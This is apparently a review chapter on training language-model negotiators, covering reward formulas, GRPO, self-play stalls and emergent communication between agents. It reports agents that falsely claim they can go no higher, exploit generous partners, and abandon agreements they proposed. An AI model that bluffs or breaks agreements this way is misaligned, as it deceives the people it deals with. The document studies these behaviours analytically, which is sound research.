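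The fair reward would have discouraged that deal. Under the formula, a 5–5 split is worth 5 to the agent, but a deal that gives it 7 points and its partner 10 is worth only 4.75. A prosocial agent, unlike a fair one, would prefer the second deal because it yields 17 points in total. This difference may be why fair agents and their partners earned a combined 12.0 to 12.7 points on successful deals, compared with 13.4 for the selfish agent with the selfish partner. People still liked the fair agents better overall and were more satisfied with the results.

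The failure rates are not directly comparable with those from 2017. In nearly 30% of the negotiations, the two sides entered different final deals, and Chawla and colleagues corrected most of these mismatches by hand after reading the conversations. The original rules would have given both sides zero for a mismatch.

### Selfish and prosocial contract negotiators

An agent can become too stubborn even without a simulated human. Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained pairs of agents from scratch to agree on which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each agent had private values for the clauses, with the good ones adding up to 12 points and the bad ones to −12. An offer was a string with a zero or a one for each clause. The agents reached a deal when one repeated the offer it had just received, and the talks failed if there was no deal after 30 offers.

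The network learned only how many of its partner's decisions to reverse. A hand-written rule then picked the reversals that raised the agent's score most. Suppose six clauses are worth 2, −6, −2, −4, 7 and 3 points to the agent, and its partner offers to include the first three and the last, for a total of −3 points. If the network outputs three, the rule removes the second and third clauses and adds the fifth, which raises the agent's score to 12.

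All agents received a reward of −0.5 if the talks failed. If they reached a deal, selfish agents received their own points. The agents that Sunder and colleagues call prosocial received their own points only if the deal was Pareto-optimal and gave both sides a positive score, and −0.5 otherwise. This differs from training an agent on the sum of both rewards.

Pairs that had trained together agreed in 88% to 96% of test negotiations. In the pair of selfish agents, one learned to concede more than the other, and they scored 0.54 and 0.69 of the maximum. The researchers then paired the higher-scoring agent with a selfish agent that had trained with a prosocial partner. Both were used to partners that conceded, and they agreed only 59% of the time.

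The researchers also asked 38 colleagues to play three rounds against each agent. The two selfish agents reached agreement in 72% and 74% of these games, and the two prosocial ones in 87% and 93%. The selfish agents scored only slightly more, with 0.58 and 0.61 of the maximum compared with 0.57 and 0.58 for the prosocial agents. Their human opponents scored about 0.4, compared with about 0.6 for people playing the prosocial agents. The human players earned a bonus for each game in which they outscored the agent, so someone who was losing had less reason to accept a deal than in an ordinary negotiation.

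A fifth agent learned to choose at each turn which of the other four should make the offer. It began with selfish offers and later switched to generous ones, following the same sequence against every type of agent. It reached agreement with people in 88% of games and scored 0.57 to their 0.56.

### How much the simulated partner explains

These experiments showed that a small network can learn to bargain in English from example dialogues and a score, without anyone labelling the negotiating moves. They also showed that the network's score against a practice partner is a poor predictor of how it will do with people. Lewis and colleagues' imitation model came within four percentage points of the human agreement rate, so most of the later drop in agreement came from training and planning against a partner that gave in too easily.

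Other limits had different causes. The misleading "I agree" came from a pattern in the human dialogues, where those words usually appeared near the end. The mismatched final deals came from errors by the networks and the people. Because the game had fixed values and a single meeting, the agents had no reputation to protect and no chance to break a deal.

The choice of practice partner still matters with larger models. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language models with nine billion parameters on the same game. Agents that practised with a fixed partner agreed with it in 86% to 90% of negotiations, but with copies of themselves in only 46% to 56%. One of these agents did just as well with an unfamiliar model as with its practice partner, so the drop depends on which partner the agent meets. When both sides learned during training, agreement with two unfamiliar models reached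 93% to 98%. The researchers did not test these agents with people.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested language models with people as well as in self-play. After practising the game with copies of themselves, the models scored 14 to 17 times as high as before in self-play, but only 2.5 to 6 times as high with humans.

Using a better language model to play the human does not solve the problem either. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 49.0% of messages from customers simulated by GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15.3% of messages from people. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) compared simulated replies with those of real customers at the same points in sales conversations. Real customers who did not buy showed resistance in 25.1% of their replies, while their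 simulated versions showed it in only 13.5%. When Chen told the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested, it became more reluctant on average, but much of the added reluctance appeared in the simulated versions of customers who had bought.

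## What does reinforcement learning change in language models that bargain?

The networks that Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017 had to learn English and bargaining together from a few thousand dialogues. Today's language models can discuss a price without any negotiation training, but many bargain badly. They open close to their limit, give in early and sometimes offer more than they are allowed to spend. Four studies from 2026 used reinforcement learning to improve their bargaining. Most of the trained agents earned more, largely by asking for more, and in several cases nearly all of the gain came out of their partner's share.

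### Scoring a deal by rule

In the simplest of these negotiations, a buyer and a seller bargain over the price of one item. The buyer has a budget and the seller has a cost, and neither knows the other's figure. Economists call this private limit a reservation price. If the budget is $60 and the cost is $20, any price in between leaves both sides better off, and the price determines how they split the $40 surplus.

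Training repeats the same cycle many times. The model receives a prompt with its role, the item, its private limit and the rules, then bargains with a partner over several turns. Each turn contains some private reasoning, a message to the partner and a formal move, such as an offer of $35. Because offers are formal moves, the experimenters don't have to guess whether a price mentioned in conversation was a real offer. When one side accepts or quits, or the turns run out, a fixed rule calculates a reward from the outcome, so nobody has to rate the dialogues. A learning algorithm then uses the reward to adjust the model's weights.

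Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with the reward

(B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P the price and C the seller's cost. In the example above, a price of $30 earns 0.75 and a price of $60 earns nothing. Failing to agree also earns 0. For some products the budget is below the cost, so no deal can suit both sides. The experimenters' software stops the seller from selling at a loss, which means that any deal in such a case must exceed the budget and the reward is negative. A buyer that offers more than its budget, or breaks the required format, receives −1 and the negotiation ends.

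### Four attempts at the same negotiation

The usual learning algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024. It has the model play the same negotiation several times, with the same item and the same private limits, and compares the results. Each dialogue's advantage is

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a buyer with $60 bargains four times with a seller whose cost is $20. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.28.

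| Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at $30 | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| Deal at $40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Deal at $50 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| No deal | 0.00 | −1.34 |

As in REINFORCE, the first two dialogues become more likely and the last two less likely. The deal at $50 saved the buyer $10, but its other attempts show that it could have done better. If the other three attempts had failed, the same deal would have had an advantage of 1.73. If all four had ended the same way, every advantage would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the group.

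Lewis and colleagues compared each score with the agent's average over all its past negotiations, so an easy item could make a poor performance look good. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO because results depend heavily on the item and the private limits. GRPO still gives every word the model wrote in a dialogue the same advantage, so a pointless remark in a successful negotiation becomes more likely along with the offer that made it succeed. Training can separate the two only over many negotiations.

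To keep one lucky dialogue from changing the model too much, GRPO limits the size of each update. If ρ is a word's new probability divided by its old one, the algorithm maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a word from a good dialogue earns no further credit once it is 20% more likely than it was when the model wrote it. Many versions also subtract a penalty when the model moves away from its starting point, which serves much the same purpose as the imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues mixed in. Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero.

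### How a buyer's offers changed during training

Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the buyer and used a copy without this training as the seller. They took 930 products from a record of Amazon prices and kept 128 for testing. At each of 60 training steps, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, with at most six messages from each side.

The buyer's behaviour went through four phases during training. Before training, its first offer was usually close to its budget. During the first 12 steps, its opening offers fell steeply because cheaper deals earned more reward. From step 12 to step 20, it opened so low that the seller kept refusing. Conversations grew longer, the agreement rate fell to its lowest point, and the average reward stayed flat because a few very cheap deals offset many failures. Over the next ten steps, the buyer raised its opening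 offers slightly and reached more deals. After step 30, its opening offers fell again, but this time it closed about 90% of the possible deals.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to growing skill in persuasion, but their own example gives this only limited support. Both versions of the buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then its entire budget, and earned a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, and the seller answered that it could not go below $30. The buyer tried $25, then offered $30 while claiming that it could go no higher. The seller accepted, and the buyer earned a reward of 0.79. The buyer argued only that money was tight and that $25 was fair, so its low opening and small increases may explain most of the improvement. Sending the same offers without words would show how much the wording adds, but the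 researchers did not try this.

The clearest improvement was that the buyer stayed within its budget more often. The untrained buyer offered more than its budget in 10.4% of test negotiations, and the trained one did so in 0.1%. The trained buyer also learned to walk away from products it could not afford.

### A larger share of the same total

Liu and colleagues then gave other models the buyer's role, with the same untrained Qwen3 model as the seller. The table shows a selection.

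| Buyer | Average reward | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus in deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 0.77 | 92.0% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 91.8% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 91.2% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 91.8% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no reasoning | 0.29 | 78.1% | 40% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.11 | 79.3% | 17% |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73.4% | 24% |
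| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.01 | 74.8% | 16% |

Stronger models have appeared since, so the result no longer compares the Qwen3 buyer with the best available models. It shows that a model's size poorly predicts how well it bargains without training. However, the Qwen3 buyer had bargained with the same seller tens of thousands of times in training, while none of the other buyers had trained for this task.

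In a negotiation over a single price, the two sides can increase their total gain only by closing more of the possible deals. Training raised the share that the Qwen3 buyer closed from 73.4% to 92.0%. The trained buyer closed practically the same share as GPT-5.4 but took almost twice as much from each deal. The seller gained an average of about 52% of the available surplus against GPT-5.4 and about 15% against the trained buyer. With both disagreement points at zero, the Nash bargaining solution would split each surplus in half, but the reward gave the buyer no incentive to stop at half.

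The two sides' total gains could even shrink with a tougher partner. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer closed 75.0% of the possible deals, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91.4%. Liu and colleagues report a higher average reward for the trained buyer, 0.41 compared with 0.18. But they also give 0.41 as its share of the surplus in completed deals, and the two figures can't both be right if a quarter of the negotiations failed. If 0.41 is the share per completed deal, the average reward is about 0.31, which is still higher than 0.18. Even so, the two sides together lose gains that a less demanding buyer would have secured.

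The result was the opposite when the researchers told the seller to refuse nearly every offer. The trained buyer reached a deal in 40.0% of negotiations, while no other model did so in more than about 8%.

### Why some good deals have to fail

It is tempting to count every missed deal as a mistake. A theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 shows why this is wrong when limits are private. Suppose the buyer's and the seller's values are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap, so that it is uncertain whether a deal is possible. Then no protocol can meet all four of these conditions at once:

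- The two trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Each does best by being honest about its value.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else puts money into the deal.

For example, suppose a seller with a cost of $20 can name one price, and the buyer is equally likely to have $30 or $60. Asking $30 always leads to a sale and a profit of $10. Asking $60 leads to a sale half the time, at a profit of $40, so the average profit is $20. The seller does better by asking $60, even though it then never sells to a buyer with $30. A better protocol can reduce the number of lost sales, but under the theorem's conditions none can prevent them entirely.

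Full agreement is therefore the wrong target for self-interested agents with private values. The theorem limits what such agents can achieve, but it doesn't account for every failure, because a pair of agents can fall well short of that limit.

A high agreement rate may also include deals that one side should have refused. In about 35% of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generated, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no price could be profitable for both. They ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models that they had not trained to bargain. OpenAI's o3 had both the highest agreement rate and the largest share of the surplus in either role. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit and then conceded enough to close the deal. But when o3 was the buyer and no mutually profitable deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations.

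### When reward undoes what imitation taught

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then used GRPO to train them against a fixed GPT-4.1, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller.

The researchers name three difficulties that training on mathematics problems does not pose. One is that negotiations can get too long. Each round adds about 1,100 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, so a ten-round negotiation can approach the training limit of 16,000. Bergemann and colleagues ended overlong dialogues artificially with a reward of zero, in a way that left the model's weights almost unchanged, because throwing them out would have left only short negotiations to learn from.

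Another difficulty is that a model's environment includes its opponent, so it changes when the opponent does. Using a fixed GPT-4.1 as the opponent kept training stable but exposed the model to only one style of bargaining. The researchers therefore also tested the models against o3-mini, which was not used as an opponent in training.

The last difficulty is that the reward has to cover form as well as outcome. A model that writes flawless offers and accepts terrible deals has failed, but one that can't write a valid offer never gets as far as a deal. The reward was

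R = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × successful commands + 0.5 × consistency + share of surplus

and each part lies between 0 and 1. The agent loses points for consistency if it accepts an offer worse than one it refused earlier, or proposes terms worse than those its opponent has already rejected.

Imitation and reward then pulled the models in different directions. These are some of the results against GPT-4.1.

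| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of surplus in deals | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Possible deals closed by 14B seller | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller's sales at a loss when no good deal existed | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

After imitation training, the models held out for better terms. They also did better on cheap items, where there is little room to bargain. On the cheapest fifth, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. GRPO then removed these improvements. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gives a surplus score of 0 both for walking away and for accepting a deal at a loss, so the model has no incentive to avoid the loss. Liu and colleagues' penalty of −1 for exceeding the budget avoids this problem.

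This explains the sales at a loss. The 14B seller's shares also shrank, but closing more deals on worse terms was a sensible response because it raised the seller's average earnings. After imitation, the seller closed 49.3% of possible deals and took at most 68% of the surplus in any price range, so it earned less than 34% of the available surplus on average. After GRPO, it earned about 40%.

The 8B buyer did worse by the same measure. After imitation, it closed about 70% of possible deals and took 40.8% of the surplus in each deal it closed, which averages 28% across all possible deals. After GRPO, it could have averaged no more than 20%, even if it had closed every deal. The lack of a penalty for bad deals doesn't explain why the buyer would give up a strategy that earned it more. The points for consistency may have played a part, because an agent that accepts an early offer has little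 chance to contradict itself.

### Which sellers learn, and who pays

Small models are much cheaper to run, so whether they can learn to bargain matters commercially. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers. The contracts had seven to ten terms. Buyer and seller always wanted opposite things on some terms, such as the price, but each had its own preferences on the others, so both could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. In one car sale, the seller offered to accept $40,000 if the buyer added a service plan and accessories.

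The seller's score ran from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and a failed negotiation counted as −0.3. Even the worst contract scored higher than no contract, so the scoring gave the sellers no incentive to learn when to walk away. They trained by negotiating with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. In the tests, each seller took part in 1,152 negotiations with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, both newer than the models in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

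The researchers first trained all four models with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. They then tripled the rate and tested the models after roughly half as many training steps.

| Parameters | Untrained | Common learning rate | Tripled learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
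| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the common learning rate, the smallest model learned nothing measurable, and larger models gained more. At the tripled rate, all four models improved, and the 4.5-billion-parameter model improved most. Testing only the common rate could have wrongly suggested that the smallest model cannot learn to negotiate. The trend with size is uncertain because Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the two smallest models have a different internal design from the others. On car sales, which they had kept out of training, only two of the eight gains were clearly above zero.

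The trained 12-billion-parameter seller also outscored Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) in the same role. Training doesn't explain all of this result, since the untrained 12-billion-parameter model already did as well as those two models.

Training most visibly changed how the larger models opened negotiations. At the tripled rate, the 31-billion-parameter seller named specific terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26.0% before training. But these openings may not have caused the gains, because the 4.5-billion-parameter seller gained the most and opened this way in only 20.7% of negotiations.

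Tabacof and Joglekar measured both sides' scores, so their results show whether the seller's improvement lowered the buyer's score. The table compares trained and untrained sellers on negotiations where both reached a deal.

| Seller | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion, common rate | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12 billion, common rate | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
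| 31 billion, common rate | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 4.5 billion, tripled rate | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12 billion, tripled rate | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion, tripled rate | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the common rate, the buyer lost about nine tenths of what the two largest sellers gained, and the combined scores hardly changed. At the tripled rate, the buyer lost only about half of what the seller gained, so these sellers found contracts worth more in total. The reward was the same in both cases and did not depend on the buyer's score. A one-sided reward can therefore lead to better contracts for the pair, but only as a by-product. With one training run per version, it is unclear why this happened more at the higher rate.

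Practice partners still shaped what the sellers learned. The smallest model's average score rose by 0.050 at ten times the common rate, compared with 0.037 at the tripled rate. At the higher rate, it gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, a relative of its practice partners, but nothing measurable against Claude Sonnet 5. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and in failed negotiations it repeated its demands until time ran out. Lewis and colleagues' agents showed the same weakness with people. All the test partners in these four studies were language models, so the studies don't show how the trained agents would do with human customers.

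### When self-play stops teaching

When a model practises against itself, its opponent improves along with it, unlike a fixed partner. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, found that this kind of training can stall. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on three language games. In one, the players traded five kinds of goods that they valued differently, and in another they split a sum of money under secret instructions. A win earned 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

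In the trading game, the 4-billion-parameter model's training reward and game length looked normal, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. After a short period of variety, nearly all its practice games ended the same way. The average reward then equaled the reward of almost every game, so the advantages shrank to zero. The same thing happens in GRPO when all four dialogues are identical, but here it extended across training.

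The remedy detects the stall and changes what each result is compared with. Wang and colleagues keep two running averages of the reward, one that follows recent games closely and one that changes slowly. When the two agree, results have stopped changing. That alone could mean that the model has learned to play well, so the method also measures how varied the results are, with H equal to 1 if wins, draws and losses are equally common and 0 if every game ends alike. The strength of the intervention is

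λ = (1 − tanh |fast average − slow average|) × √(1 − H)

where tanh turns the gap between the averages into a number between 0 and 1. As λ approaches 1, the method compares the most common result with the highest past value of the fast average, and rarer results with the lowest. Suppose that nearly all games are draws and that the fast average has ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. A draw then has an advantage of −0.4 instead of 0, and a rare win has 1.4 instead of 1. The model moves away from its habit and towards whatever produced the win.

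With this change, the 4-billion-parameter model won 32.4% of trading games against three commercial models, compared with 20.7% for the best other training method. Much of this advantage disappeared in less familiar games, where the researchers drew new values for the goods each time and allowed fewer turns. The model won 15.4% of these games, compared with 14.5% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

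The scoring also limits what these agents can learn about agreement. A player wins by finishing with more than its partner, so a trade that benefits both equally earns at most a draw, and one that benefits the partner more can turn a draw into a loss. Wang and colleagues describe their games as zero-sum, like Littman's soccer game, although trading goods that two people value differently can make both better off.

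## Do negotiating agents develop a language, and does it stay readable?

Agents that start without a language can sometimes invent a code, but in a well-known bargaining experiment only agents with a shared reward clearly did so. The language models in the 2026 bargaining experiments knew English before they were trained to negotiate. Agents like these can lose their English, because training for reward may pull their messages away from ordinary usage.

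### Bargaining with meaningless symbols

In each of Cao and colleagues' games, the pool held up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent had private values from 0 to 10 for one item of each kind. With each proposal, an agent could send up to six symbols from a set of 11 that had no meaning at first.

The researchers could separately open or close two channels, one that showed proposals to the partner and one that transmitted the symbols. With the proposal channel closed, the environment still carried out any accepted proposal, so agents accepted divisions they could not see.

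Some pairs were self-interested and others prosocial. Each pair trained for 500,000 batches of 128 games. The table shows the joint reward as a fraction of the best possible, averaged over 20 training runs with different random starting points.

| Agents | Symbols only | Proposals and symbols | No channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

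The symbols did not help self-interested agents. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and each agent asked for the whole pool on every turn, so one of them got everything.

The same kind of agent did bargain when proposals were visible. In one game with five peppers, five cherries and a strawberry, agent A valued a pepper at 8 and a cherry at 7, while B valued them at 8 and 3. B first asked for four peppers and two cherries, then gave up one of the cherries, and A accepted. A scored 37 and B scored 35, for a total of 72 out of a possible 77. The offers were binding and the designers had fixed their meaning, so the agents did not need to invent a language.

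Prosocial agents did learn to use the symbols, but this raised their score only from 0.95 to 0.99. They could do well without them by following a simple rule, such as letting one agent take everything that has any value to it. The symbols also made their results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.02.

The comparison changes when every game can last the full ten turns. Prosocial agents then averaged 0.95 with symbols and 0.85 with no channel. Three quarters of the results with no channel were 0.90 or better, so a minority of very poor results pulled down the average. Self-interested agents averaged 0.74 with symbols and only 0.23 with no channel. Cao and colleagues do not explain this large gap, and the scores alone can't show whether the agents understood each other.

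### What the symbols conveyed

To find out what the symbols meant, the researchers trained another network to predict the agents' private values from their messages and the item pool. For prosocial pairs, it predicted the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but the first agent's only 26% of the time. The second agent had learned to communicate its values, and the first had learned to use that information to propose a division. For self-interested pairs, the network did little better than chance on either agent's values.

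In one prosocial game, two agents were dividing four peppers, five cherries and a strawberry, and neither could see the other's proposals. The strawberry was worth 9 to the first agent and 10 to its partner. The first agent proposed to take the cherries and the strawberry. After its partner sent the string 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4, the first agent proposed to take only the cherries, which led to the best possible division.

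Another experiment mainly tested whether self-interested agents could exploit prosocial ones and whether prosocial agents could cooperate with each other. One agent trained with ten partners in turn, either one or five of them prosocial and the rest self-interested. In some versions each partner had a name tag. The researchers then tested the agent with only its prosocial partners.

Name tags helped self-interested agents exploit generous partners. When proposals were visible and one of the ten partners was prosocial, a self-interested agent that moved first scored 0.81 without name tags and 0.96 with them. Among prosocial agents, Cao and colleagues found only one group that used symbols to convey information. It had five prosocial partners and no name tags, and reached a joint score of 0.98. The researchers suspect that name tags let agents recognise prosocial partners without paying attention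 to their messages.

Even this group did not share one language. The researchers ranked each partner's symbol pairs by frequency and found that the correlations between partners' rankings ranged from −0.23 to 0.27, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Decoding one partner's messages would therefore have been little help in decoding another's.

People can also misread a code that seems simple. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a game in which one agent sees two pictures and sends a symbol to tell its partner which one to choose. The symbols probably compared simple visual properties of the two pictures, such as brightness, though they might appear to name objects because the agents trained on pictures of about 500 kinds of objects. The agents did nearly as well when the pictures contained only random noise.

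### Cheap talk between agents with different interests

Cao and colleagues link the self-interested agents' failure to a 1982 theorem by Crawford and Sobel. They take it to mean that agents should not be expected to communicate once their interests differ by a finite amount, but the theorem allows some communication if the difference is small enough.

Suppose a branch office knows how much money a project needs, and any amount from $0 to $100,000 is equally likely. Head office wants to send exactly that amount, while the branch wants $10,000 more. If head office believed exact figures, the branch would add $10,000 to each one, so exact figures are not credible.

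The branch can still credibly say whether its need is small or large. Suppose it says "small" for needs below $30,000 and "large" for the rest. Head office then sends the average need for the reported group, either $15,000 or $65,000. A branch that needs exactly $30,000 would like to receive $40,000, and each payment is $25,000 away from that. The branch prefers the smaller payment if it needs less than $30,000 and the larger one if it needs more, so it has no reason to lie.

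If the branch wants b dollars more than it needs, the boundary between "small" and "large" is $50,000 − 2b. When b is small enough, the branch can credibly use more than two categories to give more precise information. Once b reaches $25,000, the boundary falls to zero and no message can convey anything. For any b, there is also an equilibrium in which head office ignores every message and the branch has no reason to make its messages informative. Agents that start with meaningless symbols can easily settle into this equilibrium and fail to leave it.

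*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) studied learning agents in a game with a sender and a receiver, varying how much the two agents' goals conflicted. Agents communicated more when they had more interests in common, and standard learning methods were enough to produce some communication when their goals partly conflicted.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also revisited the negotiation game in which self-interested agents had failed to communicate. When they slightly modified the game, agents with competing interests did communicate. The researchers conclude that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it. In the original game with hidden proposals, an agent could promise a fair split and then secretly ask for everything, so its partner had little to gain from listening.

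Agents can fail to develop a code even when their interests coincide. A speaker gains nothing by sending clear messages until a listener responds to them, and the listener gains nothing by responding until the messages are clear, so both may have to change at once, as in the climbing game. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) added two training objectives, one encouraging speakers to send different messages in different situations and one encouraging listeners to respond. Both objectives made learning easier in a one-step task, and agents trained with them also performed better in a longer task.

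Self-interested agents can benefit from a similar incentive. Lazaridou and Baroni report that Jaques and colleagues saw little benefit from ordinary cheap talk in games where individual and collective rewards conflict. When Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing others, the agents coordinated better and earned more as a group. In both cases the designers rewarded communication itself, so the agents did not discover its value from the task alone.

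### Do the messages change what the partner does?

An agent's message can carry information that its partner doesn't use. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend on what it sees or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives affect its behaviour.

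In one study, pairs of agents with partly overlapping interests were trained on games in which each agent chose one of two, four or eight actions. Both agents saw both sets of payoffs, and each sent the other one symbol before acting. When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents settled on fixed actions or cycled between actions without communicating. When the payoffs changed every round, each agent's symbols began to match its next action, as if it were announcing its plan.

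The researchers then repeated the training but replaced each message with a random symbol before it reached the partner. In the table, the strength of the link is how much information a message carries about the sender's own action, with 0 meaning none.

| Actions per agent | Link, normal messages | Link, scrambled messages | Games where changing the message had almost no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
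| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 99.9% |

The link between an agent's messages and its actions was just as strong when no partner could have learned from the messages. It arose because each network used the same internal layers to choose an action and a message. Those layers learned to sort situations by the best action, and the messages reflected that sorting. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and messages, the link almost disappeared. The listeners did not need the messages, because they could predict their partner's action about as well from the payoffs.

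The last column comes from a more direct test, called the causal influence of communication. It keeps the situation fixed, swaps one message for another, and measures how the receiver's action probabilities change. For one situation, the influence is

Σₘ Σₐ p(m) × p(a | m) × log₂ (p(a | m) / p(a))

Here p(m) is the probability of message m, p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after that message, and p(a) is its average probability of taking a. If two messages are equally likely, and the receiver always goes left after one and right after the other, the influence is 1 bit. If the receiver's probabilities are the same after both messages, the influence is 0. For longer interactions, the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) gives a version that compares how uncertain the receiver's actions are with and without the messages.

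Shutting off the channel after training is a weaker test. A network may perform badly because it has never seen empty messages, even if the messages it trained with contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues do accept it as evidence that agents use the channel if they earn more reward when trained with one than without. Lazaridou and Baroni are more cautious, because adding a channel also adds network capacity, which may help agents learn even if they don't communicate.

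By these standards, the prosocial agents of Cao and colleagues clearly signalled, since another network could predict their values from their messages. The evidence that they listened is less direct, because the researchers did not swap messages and check how the partner's next proposal changed. It consists of the higher joint score and examples like the one with the strawberry.

### Negotiators that already share English

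Language models do not have to invent a code, but they still have to turn a conversation into a joint action. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested whether Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could do this without further training.

Two agents buy materials from a shared pool for private projects. A project might need three units of wood and two of stone and be worth 50 points. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then choose their purchases at the same time. The messages are not binding. If the agents together try to buy more of any material than the pool contains, both earn nothing in that round. Each game lasts four rounds.

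The researchers varied the level of conflict, measured as the best possible joint reward as a percentage of the sum of what each agent could earn with the pool to itself. At 100% the agents' best plans are compatible, and at 50% they conflict strongly. The main experiment had 720 games with 2,880 rounds. The comparison without messages was much smaller, with only four games for each combination of model, partner condition and level of conflict. In that comparison, each model played only with a copy of itself.

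| Best joint reward compared with separate maxima | Joint efficiency, silent | Joint efficiency, talking | Rounds within supply, silent | Rounds within supply, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 80% | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 100% | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Joint efficiency is the agents' combined reward as a share of the best possible. Most of the improvement came from agents no longer buying too much. Under the strongest conflict, agents that stayed within supply earned about 83% of the best joint reward without talking and 91% after talking. Both agents lose everything if they buy too much, so each has good reason to tell the other roughly what it will take. Because these models had a common language from the start and an obvious shared interest in using it, the result doesn't contradict the fruit and pepper game, where self-interested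 agents failed to communicate with symbols.

The models still missed many good deals. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when given all the information, but under the strongest conflict, only 33.0% of rounds with messages reached the best joint result. The researchers attribute the shortfall to failures of grounding, the process by which speakers make sure they have understood each other well enough to go on.

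In one such failure, agents did not carry out what they had agreed. A language model that classified the conversations found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the rounds in which agents bought too much. Some agents worked out a new purchase in their private notes without mentioning the split they had just proposed. Others noticed a purchase that paid them more and switched to it. The classifications are approximate. For most labels, agreement with human judgements on a sample of 40 rounds was about 0.4 or higher, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

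Agents also stopped looking for better deals too early. In 12.5% of rounds, they asked for equal amounts of a shared material, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. In games where the projects stayed the same, agents repeated their purchases after 29.2% of the rounds in which they had stayed within supply but could have done better.

Remembering earlier rounds helped only some models. Erasing one agent's memory after each round lowered the share of best joint results by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, but raised it slightly for Claude.

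Showing both agents each other's projects solved only some of these problems. In 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, joint efficiency was 85.3%, up from 79.6% for the same pair in the main experiment. But the share of best joint results went from 52.9% to 50.0%, and agents abandoned agreements about as often as before. They were also twice as likely to stick with a purchase they could have improved. Their English was readable throughout, but it didn't reliably predict what they would buy.

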